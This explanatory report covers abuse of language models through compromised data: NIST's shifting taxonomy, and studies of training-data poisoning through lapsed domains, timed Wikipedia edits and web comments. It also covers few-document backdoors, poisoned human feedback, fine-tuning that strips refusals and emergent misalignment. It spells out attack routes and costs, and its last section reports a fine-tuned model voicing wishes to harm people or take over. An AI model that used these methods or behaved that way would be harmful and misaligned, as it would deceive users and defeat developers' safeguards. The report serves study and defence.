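# Abuse of language models through compromised data sources: how harmful output is produced and how well access controls, filters and audits limit it

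## What counts as abuse through compromised data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns it has learned from a vast amount of other text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Much of the data that goes into the models, while developers build them and while they answer questions, comes from people neither the developer nor the user knows.

An attacker abuses a language model through compromised data sources by placing text where the model will learn from it or read it, so that the model serves the attacker's ends instead of its intended use. The model may then repeat a falsehood, steer people to a scam, produce insults, or help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Such text is *planted text*, whether it is in a training set or on a page that a chatbot looks up just before answering.

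Abuse through compromised data is a subject in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people deliberately make learning systems fail and what developers can do about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to give the field a common vocabulary, but its treatment of the term "abuse" has changed. The 2024 edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), lists abuse as one of four goals an attacker might have. The 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published fourteen months later, replaces abuse with a narrower category.

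### Where a stranger's text gets in

A hypothetical clinic offers its patients a chatbot for health questions. One company trained the model, another adapted it for medical use, and the clinic connected it to a website, so nobody involved has seen all the text that shaped it. Ordinary chatbots go through the same stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The 2025 edition includes an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. Publishers of such datasets may provide only a list of web addresses and leave the developer to download the pages. If a patients' charity closes and lets its domain lapse, a man who sells a supplement could buy the domain and replace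 the old page on diabetes with praise for his product. The address on the list would still work, so the new page would go into the next model's training data. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said in NIST's press notice of January 2024 that a few dozen poisoned samples can be enough for a poisoning attack.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less text, selected more carefully. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people write ideal answers for the model to imitate and had others compare answers and mark the better ones. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict those judgements and adjusted the first until its answers scored well. An outsider who wants to interfere at this stage has to get work as a rater or contribute to a shared dataset. A rater paid by the supplement seller might always choose the answer that mentions the product.

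Retrieval happens after training. When a patient asks whether the supplement is safe, software searches the web and the clinic's own document store and copies the most relevant passages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The seller no longer has to touch any training data and can instead publish a page that ranks well or comment on somebody else's page. Either can take effect as soon as the search finds it.

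The last source is the live conversation. The input usually begins with the clinic's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the patient's messages. The patient may paste in a leaflet or an e-mail in which a stranger has written something hostile. The user may also be hostile, like the Twitter users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016. If the developer keeps conversations for later fine-tuning, a hostile exchange can affect the model's behavior after the session ends.

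While a chatbot is running, its model receives the clinic's instructions, the patient's question and the passages from the search as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues, in both editions, trace many of the weaknesses of deployed models to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them as if the site's owner had written them.

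### Poisoning, backdoors, injection and jailbreaks

In *data poisoning*, the attacker controls part of the data used to train a model. The lapsed charity page is an example in pretraining, and the bribed rater is an example in fine-tuning. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave in the attacker's chosen way only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a situation. The clinic could test its chatbot for weeks and see nothing wrong if none of the tests happened to include the trigger.

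In *retrieval poisoning*, an attacker plants text in the pages or documents that a model looks up while answering, without changing the training data. It overlaps with *prompt injection*, in which untrusted text enters a prompt written by a more trusted party and acts as an instruction. The injection is *direct* when the user types the text and *indirect* when the model takes it in from a web page, document or e-mail.

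A page stating that a supplement cures diabetes is an example of retrieval poisoning. If the page has a hidden line telling chatbots to recommend the supplement and leave out the warnings, it also carries an indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition lists poisoning a chatbot's document store as a technique of indirect injection, but the distinction is useful in practice because a filter that searches for commands will find none in a page that contains only false statements.

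A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user gives a model to try to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks don't require planted text, but they are relevant here because planted text can have the same effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor whose trigger acts as a universal jailbreak, so adding one word or phrase to a request gets past the model's refusals.

### What the attacker can control

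Both editions sort attackers by what they can change. *Training data control* is the ability to insert or alter some of a model's training examples, and data poisoning requires it. *Resource control* is control over documents or web pages that the model reads while it is running. This is enough for retrieval poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and anyone who can publish a page or leave a comment has some of it.

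An attacker with *query access* can only send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, like any customer, but that is enough for a jailbreak. *Model control*, which the 2025 edition added to its list for generative AI, is the other extreme. Here the attacker can change the model's parameters, because the developer either has published them or sells a public fine-tuning service. The attacker can then train the refusals away, or build a backdoor into a model and offer it free for others to build on. The 2025 edition cites research in which such backdoors survived both further fine-tuning and additional safety training. The 2024 edition listed control of source code instead, meaning the ability to tamper with the training software or the libraries it depends on.

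A backdoor can require more than one of these powers, since someone has to plant the trigger and later enter it. The attacker may do the typing, but if the trigger is the name of a common drug, patients will enter it unknowingly.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, from full knowledge of its parameters to none. Attackers who plant text may need little of this knowledge. Oprea said in NIST's notice that most of the attacks in the taxonomy are fairly easy to mount and require minimal knowledge of the target.

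### How NIST's definition changed

Security researchers traditionally classify attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, integrity or privacy. An attack on the clinic's chatbot damages availability if the chatbot stops responding, integrity if it gives the answers the attacker wants, and privacy if it reveals patients' records. The 2024 edition added a fourth category, abuse, which is specific to generative AI and occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Vassilev and colleagues gave the examples of promoting hate speech, generating media that incites violence against particular groups, and generating code or text that helps a cyberattack.

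This definition depends on the attacker's goal, whatever the method, so it includes both a user who jailbreaks a chatbot and a stranger who plants a web page for it to read. The 2024 paper's discussion of indirect prompt injection further divides abuse into fraud, malware and manipulation. Fraud includes a chatbot recommending a fraudulent website as trustworthy. Malware includes chatbots suggesting malicious links and a worm-like case in which a model that handles e-mail reads a harmful instruction and sends it on to others. Manipulation covers disinformation, wrong summaries and the hiding of sources. The paper's example of manipulation is an experiment in which researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

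In the press notice that accompanied the edition, NIST instead described abuse attacks as inserting incorrect information into a web page or online document that an AI system then absorbs. The information comes from "a legitimate but compromised source". NIST distinguished this from poisoning, which it placed in the training phase. Taken literally, this definition, based on how the information reaches the system, excludes jailbreaks. It also excludes a scammer who builds a website from scratch, because that source was never legitimate.

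In March 2025 the category became *misuse enablement*, which means deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Refusal training is one such restriction, and a system prompt can be another. Planted misinformation, fraudulent recommendations and links to malicious sites were reclassified as integrity violations, on the reasoning that the system is working against its intended objectives and producing what the attacker wants. The 2024 edition had counted abuse among the possible results of indirect prompt injection, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues left it out, listing "at least three" results (loss of availability, integrity and privacy).

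NIST's short summary of the revisions mentions a restructured section on generative AI and a new index, but not the change of term. One likely motive is that the old categories overlapped. The 2024 edition listed wrong summaries and disinformation under integrity and then again under abuse. Applied to the clinic, the three definitions give these results:

| Incident | 2024 edition | 2024 press notice | 2025 edition |
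|---|---|---|---|
| A hacked charity page leads the chatbot to recommend a false cure | Abuse, overlapping with integrity | Abuse | Integrity violation |
| The seller's own website does the same | Abuse, overlapping with integrity | Not abuse | Integrity violation |
| A trigger planted in training data switches off refusals | Abuse | Poisoning | Misuse enablement |
| A user jailbreaks the chatbot to write scam e-mails | Abuse | Not abuse | Misuse enablement |

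The 2025 scheme is tidier, and an engineer who has to log an incident under one heading will probably prefer it. It is less suited to studying planted text, because the same poisoned dataset can teach a model both a false cure and a trigger that switches off its refusals. These would fall under separate headings, although vetting the dataset is a single job. This report therefore uses "abuse" in its wide 2024 sense, including poisoning. Since that sense could cover almost any attack, including theft of private data, the report considers only harm done through what the model produces.

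The vocabulary may change again. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November. It focuses on attacks against agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as browsing or running code. Comments close on 18 December 2026, and the March 2025 definitions stand until a final version appears.

### Who is harmed

The wide definition of abuse covers two quite different kinds of victim. In one kind of case, the user is deceived. For example, a patient asks an honest question and takes a supplement instead of insulin because a stranger planted that answer. According to the 2025 edition, indirect prompt injection often harms the system's primary user. The 2024 publication suggested that a chatbot's authoritative tone might make people more likely to fall for such manipulation than they already are on untrustworthy websites.

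In the other kind of case, the attacker is the user and harms third parties, such as the people who receive the scam e-mails or the group that the hate speech targets. A backdoor can connect the two kinds of case, since one person may plant a trigger for another to use.

The appropriate defences depend on who the victim is. A developer can log a hostile user's requests, limit them or close the account. These measures don't affect a supplement seller who has never used the chatbot, and banning the patient would punish the victim. In that case, the defender has to examine the source of the text.

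### Harmful output and the means of control

This report covers four kinds of harmful output. Falsehoods are untrue statements that a model presents as fact. Scam promotion directs people to fraudulent products, services or websites. Offensive content includes hate speech, harassment and unwanted sexual material. A dropped refusal occurs when a model gives help that its developer trained it to withhold, such as help with writing malware.

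Access controls restrict who can write to a data source, who can query or alter a model, and what the model itself can reach. Both editions recommend one such control, the cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher of a dataset releases the hashes, and the developer compares them with the hashes of the files it receives. This would catch the lapsed charity page if the publisher had recorded the page's hash before the seller bought the domain, but it would not catch a page that was already false when the publisher first listed it.

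Content filters remove or block text that looks harmful in the training data, the model's input or its output. Many use a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The 2024 paper predicts that a language model acting as a moderator could catch more than plainly harmful output, but might miss disinformation. This is a serious gap for the clinic, because a calm, well-written paragraph about a useless supplement contains nothing offensive for a filter to catch.

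In an audit, a developer's staff or outsiders systematically examine a chatbot's answers, a dataset, a model or the developer's practices. An auditor can ask the clinic's chatbot the diabetes question and check the reply against medical evidence without knowing how the false claim got in, but the auditor has to think to ask about that supplement.

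## Planted text in web-scale training data

The lapsed charity domain in the clinic example has a real counterpart. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get anything into the training data of a large model. Hundreds of earlier papers on data poisoning had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied the resulting damage.

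### Expired domains and timed edits

The first method, which the supplement seller used, is to buy a lapsed domain that a dataset still lists. Most of the datasets at risk link to captioned images instead of storing them, usually because of cost or copyright.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten of these datasets and checked which lapsed ones were for sale. An attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Older datasets had more lapsed domains, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1 percent of its images were on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

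To test whether altering a tiny share of a training set matters, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack changed the model's label for a targeted picture 60 percent of the time. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found none. Only one domain looked suspicious, and it belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

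The second method works on text. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live pages, but it publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on that. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies the article while the false text is still there, that text stays in the snapshot permanently. The software went through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict from earlier snapshots when it would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. From 18 months of edit records, they also found that about 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour.

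Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of the articles in an English snapshot. They made no edits themselves. The estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing, which would probably stop anyone from reaching that figure in practice. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they checked, because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and the timing is easier to predict.

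Both problems have fairly simple remedies. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes of their images. Wikipedia could delay each snapshot by a day and apply any reversions its editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors catch 50 percent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day.

Wikipedia is also a small part of a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus for pretraining. False text in 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's articles would therefore appear in about 0.004 percent of the corpus's documents, although developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training because they trust it.

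### Comment sections

About 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker can't edit most of those pages but can post comments on some of them. Graf and colleagues model their attacker on propagandists who post in bulk from automated accounts, but their attacker writes for crawlers instead of people. Some researchers suspect that the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites has the same aim. The attacker in their model doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, so it posts widely and accepts that most of the posts won't end up in the training data.

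To estimate how many would get through, Graf and colleagues devised a calculation called HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the stage before (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

Text planted in a web comment can reach training data only if the page accepts comments and the comment survives text extraction, the step in which software strips menus and other clutter from a page. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and detected a comment system on 3.4 percent of them. To test extraction, they took stored copies of real pages, replaced the comments with planted questions and answers of about 37 words, and ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3. The software kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.

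The third is the chance of surviving curation, in which the developer discards pages that look like junk. Only 28.8 percent of the pages passed a set of rules on such things as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4 percent passed the tests for English, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed a quality classifier, which leaves 5.5 percent. The whole calculation is then:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

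The number of pages an attacker has to try is the number of planted documents they want in the corpus divided by 0.0013. Planting 250 documents, which is enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments described below, would take roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider up to a million pages to be within reach of automated commenting.

The estimate probably understates the difficulty for an attacker, because the 3.4 percent includes pages that require an account to comment. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown by platform, only about 23 percent of the pages with comments had a form open to people without an account. An attacker limited to these would have to try about 820,000 pages. Spam protection that doesn't show in a page's code would raise that number further, but nobody knows by how much, because the researchers tested posting only on their own installation of WordPress and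 not on live websites. Other developers' pipelines may also discard more or less than Dolma 3's.

The curation step is less of an obstacle to an attacker than the 5.5 percent survival rate suggests. Only 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments survived it, so most of the losses had nothing to do with the planted text. The filters score a whole page, and 37 words at the bottom of a long article change the score very little. This may also be why Graf and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise the comments over several rounds to get more of them past the filters. Developers therefore can't do much about this route by raising the quality threshold. Filtering the corpus for dangerous knowledge, such as weapons instructions, wouldn't help either if the comment only praises a supplement. Software that recognises comments and removes them,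 or filters them separately, would address the problem more directly but would lose some useful discussion.

Advertisements fail as a way to plant text, though they look easier because anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites at once. A crawler like Common Crawl's doesn't run a page's scripts, and the advertisements only appear once the scripts run. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found that about 93 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, which does run the scripts. Most of the slots filled, but three quarters of them held a separate embedded document, whose content the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. The few slots with readable text contained only Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it from an advertiser.

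One further step can destroy planted text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before they train on them. Graf and colleagues put four kinds of planted text through such a rewrite, using another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Planted text | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |
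| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore defends well against backdoors that depend on odd strings of characters, but poorly against plain falsehoods, because a competent paraphrase preserves them. The threshold of 250 documents comes from experiments with random text after a trigger. If a developer rewrote the entire corpus, only about one in eighty such documents would survive, and the attacker would need to try some 16 million pages instead of 190,000. The threshold does not apply to the claims about companies and products, which mostly survive rewriting, because nobody derived it from text of that kind.

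### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to measure the attacker's task as a share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. By that measure, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. But the same amounts of planted text were used at every size, either 100, 250 or 500 documents scattered at random through the training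 data.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. Each planted document contained a passage of ordinary text, the trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens, in that order. To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages, once with the trigger added and once without it. They compared the continuations by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is from one token to the next and is very high for gibberish. A rise of 50 was enough to make the text visibly worse.

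The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues trained each configuration three times with different random seeds. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, bringing the total to 72 models. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

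The number of documents needed to poison a model was nearly constant across model sizes, but the largest models were, if anything, slightly easier to poison than the smallest. In the curves published by Anthropic, an AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others when 250 documents were planted. With 500 documents, the gap nearly closed.

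Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained further from a halfway point. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to cause the switch. Putting many poisoned examples into one batch (the group of examples from which a model learns in a single step) made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

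A plausible explanation for why the clean text matters so little is that a rare trigger doesn't occur in it. Billions of ordinary sentences can teach a model much about English, but they contain no evidence about what should follow a phrase that appears only in the planted documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The researchers chose gibberish, which is of little use to a scammer, because they could measure it in a model fresh from pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals can only be measured once a model has learned to refuse. They did not show that 250 documents would be enough for a more harmful behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant. They also did not give their models the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When they continued to train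 Pythia on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but with only three cases to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting into the dataset, not the number of documents needed, since someone who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. This is a fair point, and it is why the comment route deserves attention. Graf and colleagues' estimate concerns access to the dataset, while Souly and colleagues' result concerns what happens once planted text is in it. Neither group carried out a full attack, from a comment box to a working chatbot.

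### What later training removes

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already studied the stage that Souly and colleagues left out. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and planted text in 0.1 percent of the data. They then turned the models into chatbots with two rounds of fine-tuning on clean data, one on good answers and one on human preferences.

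The planted text was meant to produce four behaviours, three of them with a trigger:

- The model writes gibberish.
- The model repeats the prompt it has received, which could expose private instructions.
- The model complies with harmful requests.
- The model favours one product over a rival, or asserts a false fact, whenever a user asks about it. This one needs no trigger.

The gibberish attack remained almost as effective after later training, and at some model sizes the trigger produced gibberish every time. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on this measure. The poisoned models also continued to repeat their prompts. In models with more than a billion parameters, this revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written attack extracted from an unpoisoned model. The planted false beliefs and product preferences persisted too. The test for these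 was whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the competing answer.

Compliance with harmful requests did not persist after the later training. A safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe answers when the trigger was present. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often by making their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5 percent of the data in a full run, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer on demand. The result therefore offers limited reassurance, since a stronger model might be able to write one.

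They tested smaller shares of planted text only for gibberish, the most effective of the four attacks. It still survived when the planted share fell to 0.001 percent, or one million tokens in 100 billion. That is a little more than twice the number of tokens Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor before any later training. The two results are reasonably consistent and suggest that a gibberish backdoor planted with a few hundred documents could reach a finished chatbot.

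Of the attacks that matter most to the clinic, the one on refusals failed in the form Zhang and colleagues tried, but the one on beliefs worked. Because the belief attack has no trigger, it could affect anyone who asks about the targeted subject.

### False medical claims

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alber and colleagues used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. They planted some in the Pile, a public training dataset that includes a large collection of medical papers. The main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 percent. The replacement took 2,000 articles.

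Even with an increase of 4.8 percent, most of the model's output would have been no worse than before. But the attack was cheap, and the model produced falsehoods about vaccines without a trigger. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not detect the poisoned models.

The likely reason is that such benchmarks cover all of medicine and consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. A model can do as well on them as before and still make unprompted false claims about vaccines in conversation. A clinic that chose its chatbot by benchmark score would not notice the difference. Hackaday's *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025), an account of the study, explains that neither further training nor giving the model documents to consult reliably fixes the problem.

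Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between items such as drugs and diseases, including which drugs treat which diseases. Software flags any medical claim in an answer that the graph doesn't support. If an answer from the clinic's chatbot included the claim that a supplement cures diabetes, the software would look for a link between the two, find none and flag the claim.

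Like an audit of the chatbot's answers, this method works however the falsehood got in, but it is only as good as the graph. A true finding from last month may have no link yet, and a strict check would flag it along with the false cure. Much medical advice also can't be reduced to a link between two items. "You can stop taking your insulin once you feel better" names a real treatment for a real disease, but the advice to stop taking it is dangerous.

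### Whether size protects a model

If a fixed number of planted documents is enough to compromise a model, larger training sets do not protect larger models. Graf and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Besides estimating how many comments would reach a corpus, they trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave the favoured answer a higher probability on questions it had not seen.

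When the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the data, it moved the models by about 19 to 21 points, regardless of size. Graf and colleagues then instruction-tuned the models, which means fine-tuning them on clean examples of questions and good answers. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40 percent. The 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7 points and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, both less than 15 percent.

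The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the groups measured at different stages. Souly and colleagues stopped at the end of pretraining, and at that stage Graf and colleagues also found that size gave no protection. The figures from Graf and colleagues also allow a rough check of the fixed-count idea, since they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The model with 150 million parameters was trained on about 600,000 planted tokens, at a share of 0.01 percent, and the one with 1.3 billion on about 520,000, at a share of 0.001 percent. The smaller model moved 16.0 points and the larger 11.2, although the larger was trained on almost nine times as much text. Dilution weakened the effect, but by far less than the difference in clean text would suggest.

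The planted behaviours also differed. A rare trigger won't occur in ordinary tuning data, so nothing in tuning trains the model to stop producing what follows it. A preference for Boeing is more likely to be removed, since the tuning data is full of balanced answers to ordinary questions. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish survived so well, but not why their product preferences survived too, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used different data for the later training and planted more text, so the result may depend a good deal on the training setup, and Graf and colleagues tried only one.

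The trend is also less firm than the percentages make it look. The largest model retained more than the second largest, and after tuning it favoured the planted answer by 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at planted shares of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent, so a hundredfold increase in planted text made almost no difference. With 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, differences this small could easily be noise.

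The best evidence since then suggests that larger models do not lose more of the planted behavior in later training than smaller ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They used the same amount of text and the same planted share for every model, so that only size varied. The planted text was meant to make the agent run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The backdoor survived three stages of clean later training, and it grew stronger with size in every configuration. In the most effective configuration, with a planted share of 0.1 percent, the backdoor worked on 13 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 93 percent in the largest, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

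Hu and colleagues also provide some evidence for the caveat about harmful behaviours. When they cut the planted text to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' result, their largest agent ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts. This was a single training run with a weaker type of trigger, and an attacker might be content with 1.4 percent if the agent has many users. Still, the figure of 250 documents, which was for gibberish output, clearly doesn't apply to every other behaviour.

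The four pretraining experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Parameters | Held constant across sizes | Planted behaviour | Clean later training | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Amount of planted and clean text | Four kinds | Two stages | Stronger for repeating prompts, otherwise no clear pattern |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Number of planted documents | Gibberish after a trigger | None in the main experiment | About the same |
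| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Share of planted text | Preference for a company, no trigger | Instruction tuning | About the same before tuning at the highest share, mostly weaker after |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Amount of planted and clean text | Harmful command after a trigger | Three stages | Stronger |

Even for a simple behaviour, a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough only within a certain range of clean data. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models learned to answer in German when the user had a certain name. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the behaviour once the average batch held less than one poisoned example, but with 1,500 it remained strong even among 400,000 clean examples. Some clean data was also necessary. One model trained on as many as 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean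 ones hardly learned to single out the name, perhaps because it had no ordinary cases to contrast them with. The workable range of clean data may well differ between pretraining and fine-tuning.

A separate question is how much poisoned data harms a model's general quality, without any trigger or target. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results fitted a power law:

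Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and a increased with model size. A higher C means more damage at a given share, but a higher a makes the damage shrink faster as the share gets smaller. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than an attacker is likely to achieve, so their result does not directly show how much damage a few hundred documents would do. It is still a reason to doubt that larger models are simply more robust.

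None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Training such a model from scratch just to poison it would cost more than most researchers can afford. As a cheaper test, Zhang and colleagues suggested that the companies that train these models could plant a few harmless backdoors in their own data, in different amounts, and check which ones still work once all training is finished.

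## Poisoned fine-tuning and feedback data

After pretraining, developers train models on far smaller datasets. Alpaca, a popular open dataset for instruction tuning, has 52,000 examples, which one person could read in a few months. An attacker who plants text in such a dataset is more likely to be discovered, but each planted example has more influence on the model.

The small size is only part of the reason. Developers use this stage to change how a model behaves, so every example directly shows the model how to answer a user. Training often repeats the same examples several times, and there is little later training that might correct a bad one. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) calls the small number of examples required "a double-edged sword", since it makes a model easy to poison as well as customise.

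Several groups of people can write to these datasets. Crowd workers write and rate answers. Users contribute whenever a developer keeps their prompts or ratings, as OpenAI did with prompts typed into its online interface when it trained InstructGPT. Researchers and volunteers publish open datasets, and developers combine hundreds of them. Customers of fine-tuning services upload the entire dataset themselves, whereas a crowd worker might supply 1 percent of one.

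### Early attacks on instructions, ratings and refusals

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied an attacker who contributes to shared datasets. They tried to make a model treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive, even an insult or a threat. They added 100 falsely labelled examples to a training set of about 5,000. On 13 tasks that were not in the training data, the model then labelled 92.8 percent of negative texts about James Bond as positive. When every planted label was correct, so a person checking the data would find no mistakes, the figure was still 55.6 percent.

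Later researchers did the same with opinions. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers shifted the political leaning of a model's answers, including on subjects the slanted answers did not cover. Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that adding clean data is a weak remedy, at least for rare triggers.

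In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, poisoned ratings affect the chatbot only through the *reward model*, which predicts human judgements. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated raters who preferred the more harmful answer whenever a request contained a secret trigger. Corrupting 0.5 percent of the ratings, or about 200 comparisons, made the reward model prefer the safer answer only 44 percent of the time when the trigger was present, down from 75 percent.

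The backdoor reached the finished chatbot reliably only when about 5 percent of the ratings were corrupt, or about 2,100 comparisons in the dataset Rando and Tramèr used. The threshold is probably this high because the attacker can't choose or score the chatbot's answers in the final stage of training. A single rater would struggle to supply 5 percent of a large dataset, but a smaller share was enough if the developer trained for longer or the attacker kept to one topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the raters' prompts in the final stage. Otherwise, the trigger would not appear there.

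Customers of fine-tuning services have the easiest task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ten other examples, which trained the model to obey and contained nothing explicitly toxic, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. A service that screened uploads for harmful text would have let these through. Ordinary datasets such as Alpaca also weakened the refusals somewhat, so a clinic that fine-tuned its own chatbot could damage the safety training by accident.

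### Emergent misalignment

In all of these attacks, the model learned roughly what the examples taught, but fine-tuning can have much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

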